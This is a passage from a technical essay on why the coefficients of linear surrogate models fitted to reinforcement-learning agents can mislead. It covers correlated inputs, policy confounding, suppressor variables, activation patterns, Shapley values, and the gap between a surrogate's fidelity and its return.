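The formula assumes that errors are random and independent from state to state. A deterministic agent's errors are the nonlinear part of its response, not random noise. Successive states also resemble each other, so 10,000 consecutive states carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. Chance plays a small role in a very long record, but if two features nearly always move together, their separate coefficients still depend on the few states where they don't. If the network behaves unusually in those states, the coefficients will reflect it.

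### How ridge and lasso divide the weight

A penalty on the size of the coefficients makes them more stable, but it also determines how correlated features share the weight. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 1 for the weights (1, 0), 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 41 for (5, −4). If the two readings are identical, ridge therefore divides the weight equally. Lasso regression penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 1, 1 and 9 for the same weights. This rules out (5, −4) but does not distinguish between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so when the readings differ slightly, a small advantage for one feature is often enough to make lasso drop the other.

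The following table shows this for two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99 and a standardised outcome. The features' correlations with the outcome are 0.80 and 0.79 in the middle columns, and these values are swapped in the last two columns. Both penalties use λ = 0.1.

| Fit | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ after exchange | w₂ after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
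| Ridge | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Lasso | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Changing two correlations by 0.01 reverses the ranking in every row, and in the least-squares row it also reverses both signs. A change this small could easily be due to chance. With 72 independent states, the standard error of the difference between the two least-squares coefficients is about 1, as large as the difference.

The units also affect the weights. If the second sensor reports numbers twice as large as the first, a small ridge penalty gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, so the second sensor contributes four fifths of f. Lasso gives the second sensor all the weight, but neither result shows which sensor the agent uses.

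### An example with wages

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* works through a real case. The data come from the 1985 Current Population Survey in the United States and cover 534 people. The model predicts the logarithm of a person's hourly wage from education, work experience and age, all in years, and from categories such as sex, occupation and union membership. The first fit uses ridge regression with a penalty of 10⁻¹⁰, which is practically none.

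In this fit, education has a coefficient of 0.0547, experience 0.0350 and age −0.0309. The page describes these as dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so each coefficient corresponds to a percentage change in the wage. With the other inputs fixed, an extra year of experience goes with a wage about 8 per cent higher, and an extra year of age with one about 7 per cent lower, even though older people earn more in the raw data.

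These numbers are so odd because whoever compiled the data apparently calculated experience as the time since a person left school. For each of the first five people listed, experience equals age minus education minus 6. The sample averages fit this rule almost exactly (17.81 years by the rule, 17.82 in the data), so there are probably few exceptions. Under the rule, nobody can be a year older with the same education and experience, so the data contain almost no pairs of people who differ in the way the age coefficient describes. When a person works for another year, age and experience both rise by one, and the predicted wage rises by about 1 per cent.

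For everyone who follows the rule, one can add 0.0309 to the age coefficient, subtract 0.0309 from the other two and adjust the constant without changing any predicted wage. This removes age from the equation:

| Feature | Coefficient as printed | Scaled coefficient | Coefficient without age | Scaled coefficient without age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.0547 | 0.143 | 0.0238 | 0.062 |
| Experience | 0.0350 | 0.433 | 0.0041 | 0.051 |
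| Age | −0.0309 | −0.362 | 0 | 0 |

Only the printed coefficients come from the page; the other columns use the standard deviations of the full sample. In the original equation, the scaled coefficient of experience is three times that of education. In the equivalent equation without age, education's is slightly larger. Multiplying by the standard deviation corrects for units, but here it gives the two largest values to features whose effects mostly cancel. The page's claim that one can "safely compare" the coefficients once they are scaled comes too early.

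It then refits the model 25 times, each time on four fifths of the sample. The coefficients of age and experience vary widely across these refits. In some, experience has a positive coefficient and age a negative one, and in the rest the signs are reversed. Without age in the model, the coefficient of experience varies much less.

scikit-learn also tries stronger penalties and chooses their strength by testing predictions on held-out data. With a ridge penalty of 10, age and experience both have positive coefficients, and their influence is smaller and more stable. Lasso keeps one of the two and drops the other, but its coefficients for them still vary a lot between refits. The page warns that a feature lasso has dropped may still be related to the outcome. For someone who wants to know whether older workers earn less, the methods give contradictory answers from the same data.

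### Why good prediction does not validate the weights

The stronger ridge penalty changed the sign of the age coefficient, but the model predicted wages about as well as before. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, because accuracy falls so slowly near the best weights that very different weights can do almost as well. Correlation makes the maximum flatter in some directions. In the two-feature example above, replacing the least-squares weights (0.90, −0.10) with (−0.10, 0.90) raises the mean squared error only from 0.36 to 0.38. With uncorrelated features, a change of the same size in the weights would add 2 to the error.

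The effect is just as strong for actions. Take two rules with four standardised features, one with weights (4, 3, 2, 1) and the other with weights (1, 2, 3, 4), which rank the features in opposite orders. Each rule pushes right if its sum is positive. If the features follow a joint normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair, the rules agree in the following shares of states:

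| Correlation between each pair | States with the same action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 93% |
| 0.95 | 97% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a surrogate could therefore reach a fidelity of 93 per cent and still reverse the whole ranking. Even a wrong sign can have little effect on fidelity. At the same correlation, the weights (4, 3, 2, −1) agree with (4, 3, 2, 1) in 96 per cent of states.

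In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found that even perfect agreement between neural networks doesn't establish which variables matter. The Rashomon effect, described by the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001, is that many different models can fit the same data equally well while suggesting that different variables matter. Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy for a task and trained several networks to imitate it, using the same pairs of states and actions but different random starting weights. They then used a model checker, a program that constructs every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition, to find networks that behaved identically.

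Some of these networks still ranked the features differently. The rankings came from saliency scores, which measure how much a small change in each feature would change the network's output. For a linear function, that sensitivity is the coefficient, so the result resembles the sensor example. It isn't direct evidence about linear surrogates, though, because a network has many more ways than a linear function to produce the same actions. The differences also mattered in practice, since Gross and colleagues report that groups of these networks voting together could be more robust than a single one when the environment changed.

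### Correlations that the policy creates

In the wage survey, the correlation comes from how people's lives run and how experience was calculated. An agent's policy helps determine which states the agent visits, so the policy can create correlations that would not exist under another policy. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start, and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It can remember the signal.

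A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal. From the first step on, it can therefore infer the signal's colour from its location and no longer needs to remember it. To test whether agents rely on location, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in a version with ice in the middle, where they slip between the upper and lower paths. The average return over ten trials dropped, which suggests that the agents had learned to choose the goal by location.

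A linear surrogate fitted to the ordinary maze would have the same problem as one fitted to the two sensors. Let the signal be 1 for green and −1 for purple, let the location be 1 on the upper path and −1 on the lower, and let positive f mean the green goal. On the usual paths, the two features are equal, so weights of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) all give the correct goal. After a slip, the features have opposite signs, so (1, 0) and (5, −4) still give the correct goal, but (0, 1) gives the wrong one and (0.5, 0.5) gives zero. SILVER's Shapley values would not reveal which feature the network uses either, because they average over visited states and so, after the first step, would give the signal and the location equal credit whatever the network does.

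Similar effects occur outside the artificial maze. Suau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents could choose actions based on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions, because under a fixed policy these indicate how far the episode has progressed. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies from 2018 to 2024 that report evidence of policy confounding.

Research on imitation learning describes the same difficulty for an imitator, which is in the same position as a surrogate. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), earlier states and actions influence every feature of the current state, so a feature that the expert ignores, such as a light on a car's dashboard, can still correlate with the expert's next action. An imitator that relies on such a feature can have a low error on its training data and even on held-out state-action pairs, since these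 contain the same correlation. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that an imitator in the Atari game Pong used the displayed score to predict the expert's actions.

### What a steady pole hides

CartPole shows how strong these correlations can be in a control task. As calculated earlier, one push to the right raises the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and lowers the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. Suppose the agent follows SILVER's DQN equation and has brought the cart to the centre and the pole upright. At x′ = 0.1 and θ′ = −0.15, f is about 0.06, so the agent pushes left. The velocities become x′ = −0.1 and θ′ = 0.14. Now f is about −0.09, so the agent pushes right, which returns the velocities to their previous values. Position and angle hardly change during these two pushes.

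If a record contained only these two states, the rule "push left when the cart is moving right" would predict every action, although it ignores the pole and could not balance it. A logistic fit with a squared penalty would give the two velocities coefficients proportional to their differences between the states, which are 0.20 for x′ and −0.29 for θ′. The cart's velocity would then have a positive coefficient, whereas its coefficient in the agent's own rule is −0.687.

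A real record also contains slower movements, which help to separate the two features. If each velocity has an additional, independent movement with a standard deviation of 0.05, their correlation is about −0.85 and the standard errors are roughly twice their uncorrelated values. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation is about −0.97 and the standard errors are about four times their uncorrelated values. So the more steadily an agent controls the pole, the harder it is to recover its coefficients from its recorded behaviour. All three ReShap equations for CartPole give the cart's velocity the sign that a working controller needs, so those records probably contained enough slower movement to get the sign right, though this is weaker evidence that the sizes of the coefficients are right.

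### Too few boundary points

Having few examples can leave coefficients just as uncertain. Qian and colleagues fitted their October 2025 surrogates for MsPacman to 36 boundary points. The linear equation for the PPO agent includes only eight of the 16 features, apparently because the other eight are zero at every boundary point. The logistic surrogate for this agent has four scores with nine numbers each. Only differences between actions matter, which leaves 27 numbers to estimate from 36 labelled states.

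(This also weakens the earlier explanation of that surrogate's huge odds. With nine free numbers per score instead of 17, a linear rule can perfectly fit only about one in a thousand of the ways to divide the 36 points between two actions, so if the surrogate does separate the actions, the number of parameters alone is unlikely to be the reason.)

The ten boundary states that Qian and colleagues print for the PPO agent show how little data supports some of the coefficients. Features 5, 7 and 11 have the three largest coefficients in the agent's linear equation, but all three features are zero in all ten states. Their coefficients must come from the other 26 points, possibly from only one or two of them. If a feature is non-zero in a single point, least squares chooses the coefficient that makes the prediction for that point exact. Suppose feature 5 were 169 in one point and zero elsewhere,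 and the rest of the equation predicted 7.4 for that point, where the agent took action 6. The coefficient would then be −1.4/169, or −0.0083, which matches the printed value. It would tell us nothing about how the agent generally responds to the feature.

Other features vary more, but together. In the same ten states, feature 10 has a correlation of 0.83 with feature 2 and −0.88 with feature 15. These two features jointly account for about 96 per cent of its variance, which corresponds to a variance inflation factor of about 22 and a standard error nearly five times as large as without correlation. (These figures are calculated from the printed values. Ten states are few, and the remaining 26 could change the result considerably.)

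Choosing states near the boundary may make the problem worse. If an agent with two actions followed a linear rule f and every recorded state lay exactly on its boundary, f would be zero in all of them. Adding any multiple of f to a surrogate would then leave its predictions on those states unchanged, so the record would contain no information about the one combination of features that decides the action. The MsPacman points come from the boundaries between 36 pairs of groups and lie only approximately on them, so the loss of information is probably less severe. ReShap avoids this problem by using all visited states, though it still depends on the correlations that the agent creates.

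### Exact coefficients and uncertain ones

If an engineer restricts the agent to a linear policy from the start, its coefficients describe the policy exactly, even when the inputs are correlated. With weights (5, −4) on the two angle sensors, f rises by 0.5 when the first reading alone rises by 0.1. Training may have arrived at these weights by accident, since (1, 0) would have earned the same return while the sensors agreed, but they still determine what the cart does when a sensor slips.

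In a linear surrogate for a neural network, the coefficient pairs (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) are competing guesses about how the network responds to each sensor. If the two sensors' readings always agree in the recorded states, adding more such states will not show which guess is right. Finding out requires testing the network on states in which the readings differ.

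## Can an input have a large coefficient and yet be unrelated to the action?

An input can have a large coefficient and yet be unrelated to the action even when we know every coefficient exactly, so collecting more data doesn't prevent it. This is separate from the previous problem, which was that correlated inputs make coefficients hard to estimate.

Suppose somebody runs CartPole on a ship. The agent should push right when the pole leans right of the true vertical, but the sensor at the hinge measures the pole's angle relative to the cart. When the deck rolls and tips the cart left by an angle d, a pole that leans right by θ gives a reading of x₁ = θ + d. A second sensor, bolted to the cart, measures only the roll, so x₂ = d. The best rule subtracts the second reading from the first:

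f = x₁ − x₂ = θ

where positive f means push right. The two coefficients are equal in size, yet the second sensor's reading contains no information about the pole's lean. If the roll is independent of the lean, the agent pushes right equally often whatever x₂ is.

Scaling the coefficients doesn't change this. If the lean has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians and the roll one of 0.1, the scaled coefficients are 0.102 and −0.100. The second sensor is still useful, because the controller always chooses the right action when it has both. If both angles are normally distributed, it would choose the right action in about 56 per cent of states with the hinge sensor alone, and would do no better than chance with the second sensor alone.

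Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. It has no marginal association with the choice, meaning the two don't vary together when the other features aren't held fixed, but it gets a non-zero coefficient because it cancels noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model that predicts the disease may then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, which gives age a non-zero coefficient even though it is unrelated to the disease.

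A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two classes and two measurements in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. The noise in the two measurements has a strong negative correlation, and the best linear rule is proportional to x₁ + 2x₂, so the uninformative measurement has twice the weight of the informative one. Scaling the coefficients reverses the ranking, because x₂ varies much less than x₁, but the scaled coefficient of x₂ is still about 43 per cent of that of x₁, even though x₂ has no association with the class.

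### From weights to patterns

Haufe and Meinecke's paper is about brain imaging, where researchers train a classifier to tell from many measurement channels what a person is doing or imagining. Channels with large weights do not necessarily lie over the brain regions involved, because each weight both amplifies the signal and cancels noise, and the weight alone doesn't show how much it does of each. The paper warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

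The proposed remedy is to turn the model around. Instead of computing f from the features, one describes each feature in terms of f:

xⱼ = aⱼf + eⱼ

where all quantities are measured from their means and eⱼ is the part of xⱼ that is uncorrelated with f. Taking the covariance of both sides with f gives Cov(xⱼ, f) = aⱼVar(f). Since f is the weighted sum of the features, its covariances with them follow from the weights and the covariance matrix of the features, S. Together these give

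a = Sw / Var(f)

The list a is called the activation pattern, or just the pattern. Its entry aⱼ is how much higher xⱼ is, on average, in states where f is one unit higher. On the ship, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so the second sensor's reading is on average no higher or lower when f is higher, despite its weight.

If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is wⱼsⱼ²/Var(f), so it has the same sign as the weight. If they are correlated, the signs can differ. Both also depend on units, so converting a feature from metres to centimetres divides its weight by 100 and multiplies its pattern entry by 100. Dividing each pattern entry by its feature's standard deviation makes the entries comparable across features with different units, because the results are proportional to the features' correlations with f.

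Patterns avoid some of the difficulties with correlated inputs. For the two identical angle sensors in the last section, all weights that give the same f have the same pattern, (1, 1). But the pattern may add little to the raw data. Haufe and colleagues show that for an ordinary least-squares fit, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the label. For such a surrogate, anyone with the recorded states and actions could compute those covariances without fitting the surrogate.

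Patterns are also sensitive to how completely a policy cancels a disturbance. If the ship's policy were x₁ − 0.8x₂, then f would be θ + 0.2d. The roll is five times as large as the lean, so the remaining fifth of it varies as much as the lean does, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.71 with f. Changing the coefficient of x₂ from −0.8 to −1 brings the correlation to zero, and changing it to −1.2 brings it to −0.71. A penalty on large coefficients or imperfect training could easily leave some of the disturbance in f, so a real suppressor will seldom have a pattern entry of exactly zero.

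### One policy with two signs

Take the policy f = x₁ − 0.5x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and positive f again means push right. If their correlation is r, the covariances with f are

Cov(x₁, f) = 1 − 0.5r

Cov(x₂, f) = r − 0.5

The coefficient of x₂ is always −0.5, but its association with the action depends on r:

| Correlation r | Cov(x₁, f) | Cov(x₂, f) | Var(f) | Pattern | Pushes to the right when x₂ is positive |
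|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | (0.8, −0.4) | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | (1.57, 1.14) | 74% |

(The last column assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution.)

At a correlation of 0.5, x₂ is a suppressor. On its own, it predicts the action no better than guessing, but adding it to x₁ raises the share of states predicted correctly from 83 to 100 per cent.

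At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ has a negative coefficient but a positive association with pushing right, and both signs are correct. The coefficient describes the effect of changing x₂ while x₁ stays fixed. For example, if x₁ stays at 0.4 while x₂ rises from 0.5 to 1, f falls from 0.15 to −0.1 and the action switches from right to left. But in the states the agent visits, when x₂ is higher by 1, x₁ is higher by 0.9 on average, which raises f by 0.9, while x₂ itself lowers it by 0.5. On average, f is therefore 0.4 higher, so the agent pushes right more often when x₂ is high.

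The coefficient's negative sign, which can be read from the equation, shows how the policy would respond if x₂ alone changed. The association's positive sign shows which action usually accompanies a high x₂, and finding it requires a record of visited states. If the same policy ran in a task where the two features were uncorrelated, the coefficient would stay at −0.5 but the association would become negative.

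This reversal can occur without sensor noise. Agents in simulated CartPole receive the exact state, but their features are still correlated. In SILVER's DQN equation, moving faster to the right favours a push to the right. The steady agent from the last section follows that equation, yet it usually pushes left when the cart is moving right, because the pole is usually swinging left at those moments. When each velocity has an extra independent movement with a standard deviation of 0.05, x′ has a correlation of about +0.54 with f, where positive f means a push to the left.

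### Simulations with known answers

With real data, nobody knows in advance which features carry the signal, so Haufe and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data with 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. They placed the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, placed a stronger disturbance in the upper left and upper right corners, and added random noise. They then fitted logistic regressions to 100 such data sets, each with 1,000 examples.

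The weights resembled the true signal pattern only loosely, with correlations of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute values and 0.76 with a penalty on squares. All three sets of weights had large values in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. A penalty that sets many weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because predicting well requires the suppressors. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. But the plain covariance of each channel with the label did about as well, so the classifier wasn't needed to locate the signal in this test.

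Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned this layout into a benchmark for other methods of scoring features. They counted a pixel as important only if it was associated with the class, and measured how well each method's scores separated these pixels from the rest. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the signal was strong enough for the classifiers to be almost always right, the pattern and three related methods came close to 1. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one example, levelled off at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, was in between.

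This result shows that many popular scores don't measure association. They could still be right about the classifier, because the benchmark defines the correct answer as association. For example, permutation importance gave more weight to the upper right corner, which held only the disturbance, than to the lower left, which held only the signal. This is wrong as a map of the signal, but it may well correctly show which pixels the classifier needs for its accuracy. The paper suggests that these methods mainly reflect how the classifier extracts the signal.

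Two years later, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced simulation with exact formulas for two features. The first contains the class label, coded −1 or 1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The weights of the best classifier then satisfy

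w₂ = −(c s₁/s₂) w₁

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values that appear in the paper's figures, w₂ is −1.01 times w₁. The suppressor's weight is therefore slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature, and more data would not shrink it.

The pattern gives the second feature, the suppressor, exactly zero. (The printed formula for the first feature omits the variance of the label, so it would also go to zero at c = 1, but the suppressor's zero is still correct.) LIME, permutation importance and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So do Shapley values based on averages over matching states, which SILVER uses. With these, the suppressor's score in a given state also depends on the value of the other feature. Accounting for correlations is therefore not enough to give a suppressor a score of zero. The paper covers only a linear problem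 with a suppressor that is perfectly unrelated to the class, and acknowledges that real suppressors probably won't be.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to models with curved boundaries. Its example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The model receives x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and outputs whether the two signals have the same sign. The best rule is the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Near any state, a linear approximation of this product has weights s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂ on the three inputs. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 these are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor, x₃, has the largest weight.

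Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear surrogate around one state and converts its weights into a pattern using nearby data. In the example, it reduced the suppressor's score almost to zero. The paper's derivation of an exact zero assumes that the covariances among nearby states equal those in the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently and by equal amounts, so the pattern becomes proportional to the weights again. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to show how the features vary together, yet narrow enough for a linear approximation to hold.

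Gjølbye and colleagues also report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on a benchmark of artificial images, after extensive tuning. A user would find it hard to tune the settings the same way without knowing the correct answers.

They relate the features to the model's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task and not the model. This choice matters for policies too, where it is between the action the agent takes and the action it ought to take. An input that the agent has learned to ignore may be associated with the best action but not with the agent's own action.

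### Used by the policy or associated with the action

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues argue that people will assume a feature described as important is related to the outcome. They therefore propose that a method should score a feature as important only if it is associated with the target. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor, since the model may include that feature only to make its output independent of it. In one example, x₁ is the target minus x₂, and the model adds the two features to recover the target. They write that intervening on x₂ would not affect the output.

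That depends on what changes. On the ship, rolling the deck by a further 0.1 radians raises both readings by 0.1, and f stays the same. If the second sensor is faulty and reads 0.1 too high, only x₂ changes, and f falls by 0.1. With a typical lean of 0.02 radians, the agent would then push left in almost every state and the pole would fall. The pattern has a zero for this sensor, so an engineer who looked only at the pattern would overlook it. Its failure makes the pole fall, so a description of how the controller works has to include it.

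In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both readings and argue that the choice depends on the application. They compare two kinds of Shapley value. The interventional kind treats the known features as independent of the rest, and for a linear model it equals the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, i.e. β(x − mean). The observational kind keeps the correlations in the data.

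They use loans to illustrate the first reading. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because that ranking orders the features by exactly the change that the replacement makes. But that change is also what a rejected applicant needs to know about the bank's model.

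For the second reading, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to correlated genes that lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer this ranking, since the model is only a means of finding them.

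In another of their examples, a linear model predicts deaths from four features that don't include body mass index. Body mass index still gets a non-zero observational Shapley value because it correlates with those features. It is the reverse of a suppressor, since it has no coefficient but is associated with the output. Observational Shapley values also give suppressors non-zero scores, so they don't meet the criterion that Haufe and Wilming propose. "True to the data" therefore covers at least two different requirements.

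Some of the disagreement is about states that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies such methods by the question each is used to answer, reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the version that keeps the correlations for risk management, because changing one feature alone tests the model on combinations the data never contain. The faulty sensor produces such a combination. The two readings on the ship have a correlation of 0.98, and a gap of 0.1 between them normally requires a lean of five standard deviations. The agent's response to that gap hardly matters to somebody describing an ordinary voyage, but it is the main concern for somebody preparing for a sensor failure.

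Sometimes the weight and the pattern both matter for the same decision. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may favour one sex, or it may be correcting for a difference between the sexes that distorts another feature, such as a test score. In the second case, its output may have no association with sex, but two applicants with the same test score and different recorded sexes still get different results. The weight shows the size of that difference, which the pattern can't, but it doesn't show whether the model scores one sex higher overall.

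There is a further reason to take the weights seriously when a policy is linear by construction. In brain imaging, the experimenter sets the task and measures the brain's response, so a classifier that infers the task from the measurements goes from effect to cause. Haufe and colleagues point out that the roles change if the experimenter controls brain activity instead and observes behaviour. An engineer testing an agent is in this second position, able to set the features and observe the action. The weights then go from cause to effect, that is, from state to action. The pattern combines this mechanism with the distribution of states the agent visits, which depends partly on its own earlier actions.

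## Do the coefficients of a surrogate describe the policy it was fitted to?

A surrogate's coefficients are evidence about the agent only to the extent that the two behave alike, and published surrogates vary widely in how closely they match their agents' behavior.

For the ReShap study, Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to the recorded behaviour of DQN, PPO and A2C agents in MsPacman, RoadRunner and LunarLander (1,000 episodes per environment). They then let each surrogate play on its own. The table gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's:

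| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

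The table leaves out the A2C agents in the two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, because neither agent ever varied its action. The RoadRunner agent, for example, chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states. Any surrogate can copy such an agent perfectly, so these two cases carry no information about the methods.

In LunarLander, the linear regression makes small errors that add up over an episode until the craft crashes. Its largest coefficient in the PPO equation, 4.57 for angular velocity, comes from a controller that cannot land, so it is poor evidence of what the PPO agent responds to. The regression probably fails largely because it treats action numbers as quantities. Linearity alone can't explain the failure, because logistic regression also uses weighted sums and keeps 99.1 per cent of the same agent's return.

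The size of the negative percentages means little. A surrogate that earned −294 points would appear in the table as −1470 per cent if its agent had earned 20 points, but as −118 per cent if the agent had earned 250. Qian and colleagues describe the A2C and DQN agents in LunarLander as the weaker ones, so the figures for their surrogates may look extreme partly for this reason. The paper shows the linear equations in full but the trees only to a depth of three. The figures for the trees come from the full versions, so a reader sees only part of what Qian and colleagues tested.

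### Agreement without return, and return without agreement

A surrogate can choose the same action as its agent in most states and still earn a very different return. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree matched the agent's action in 78.0 per cent of states and earned 45.6 per cent of its return, while logistic regression matched it in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent.

In the October 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, a logistic surrogate for the PPO agent in MsPacman had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but played poorly. A tree fitted to the DQN agent in RoadRunner had a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent but outscored the agent.

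Fidelity weights every state equally, but a wrong action does far more harm in some states than in others. A surrogate that flies a lander and chooses different actions from the original agent only in the last second before touchdown can have a fidelity of 98 per cent and still crash every time.

Disagreement between a surrogate and its agent can also be harmless. Dispoto and colleagues built a version of the pendulum task in which many actions have the same effect. The agent chooses one of 100 angles a between 0 and 4π, and the force on the cart is 3 sin(a). The sine takes almost every value four times in that interval, so about four actions produce any given force. A surrogate could choose a different action from the agent in three quarters of all states and still move the cart in the same way. Some of RoadRunner's 18 actions may overlap like this, but the paper doesn't examine this.

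A surrogate's fidelity may also be high only because the agent takes the same action in most states. In ReShap's tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman, one branch ends in a group of 76,141 states, and the agent took action 7 in 75,899 of them. Within that group, a rule that always chooses action 7 has a fidelity of 99.7 per cent, even though it has no coefficients. A surrogate's fidelity therefore needs to exceed the share of states in which the agent takes its most common action, and a fidelity of 73.0 per cent is hard to judge without knowing that share.

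The surrogate earns 198.4 per cent of the DQN agent's return, which is good for landing the craft but also shows that the surrogate is a different policy. The coefficients that make it land better may be the ones that don't describe the agent. (A linear rule might do better by smoothing over the network's erratic mistakes, but this is a guess.) Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which suits a surrogate meant to replace the agent. Fidelity matters more when the coefficients are used to describe the agent, provided that one also looks at where the two policies disagree.

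### What a single boundary averages away

A linear surrogate can misrepresent a policy even when it is fitted to unlimited data. For example, an agent in a corridor sees one object at a time, either one step to its right (x = 1) or one step to its left (x = −1). A second feature, g, is 1 if the object is a ghost and 0 if it is food. The agent moves towards food and away from ghosts.

Suppose that food and ghosts are equally common on both sides. Raising x from −1 to 1 then switches the agent's move from left to right in half of the situations and from right to left in the other half. With a move to the right coded as 1 and a move to the left as 0, linear regression gives

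f = 0.5 + 0x + 0g

and logistic regression gives both moves a probability of 0.5 everywhere. Both features have a coefficient of zero, although together they determine every move the agent makes. Scaling the coefficients doesn't help, and neither does collecting more states.

If four out of five objects are food, the regression gives f = 0.5 + 0.3x. The surrogate moves towards every object, including ghosts, and matches the agent in 80 per cent of states. A reader of the coefficients would conclude that the agent approaches objects whether or not they are ghosts.

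If the features are jointly normal and the agent's output (its probability of pushing right, for example) is smooth, Stein's lemma implies that a feature's least-squares coefficient equals the average, over all states, of the output's local slope in that feature. A coefficient of 0.1 may therefore come from a slope of 0.1 everywhere, or from a slope of 2.1 in half the states and −1.9 in the other half. Low fidelity suggests something like the second case.

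### A separate linear rule for each region

Many neural networks are already piecewise linear. They are built from ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so each network computes one linear function in each of many regions of its input space. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, report that even a small ReLU network used about 950 different linear functions in 1,000 time steps. The agent therefore has exact coefficients in every state, but very few of them apply for more than one step.

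Wabartha and Pineau limited the number of pieces. Their policy, the HyperCombinator, contains a fixed set of linear rules, and a neural network selects one to compute the action in each state. They trained it with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on simulated robot tasks. After dropping the best and worst quarters of the results, the average score was 0.81 with eight rules, 0.85 with 64, and 0.87 for an ordinary network. With eight rules, the policy scored at most 3 per cent below the ordinary network in 57 per cent of the tasks.

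Mazes were harder. A four-legged robot with 64 rules did well in all of them, but it needed more training than an ordinary network and failed more often overall. With eight rules, it could usually solve only the simplest maze, which was U-shaped.

Opposite local effects do occur in practice. In a printed example, two of the eight rules have coefficients with the same signs for features 1 to 5 but opposite signs for feature 0.

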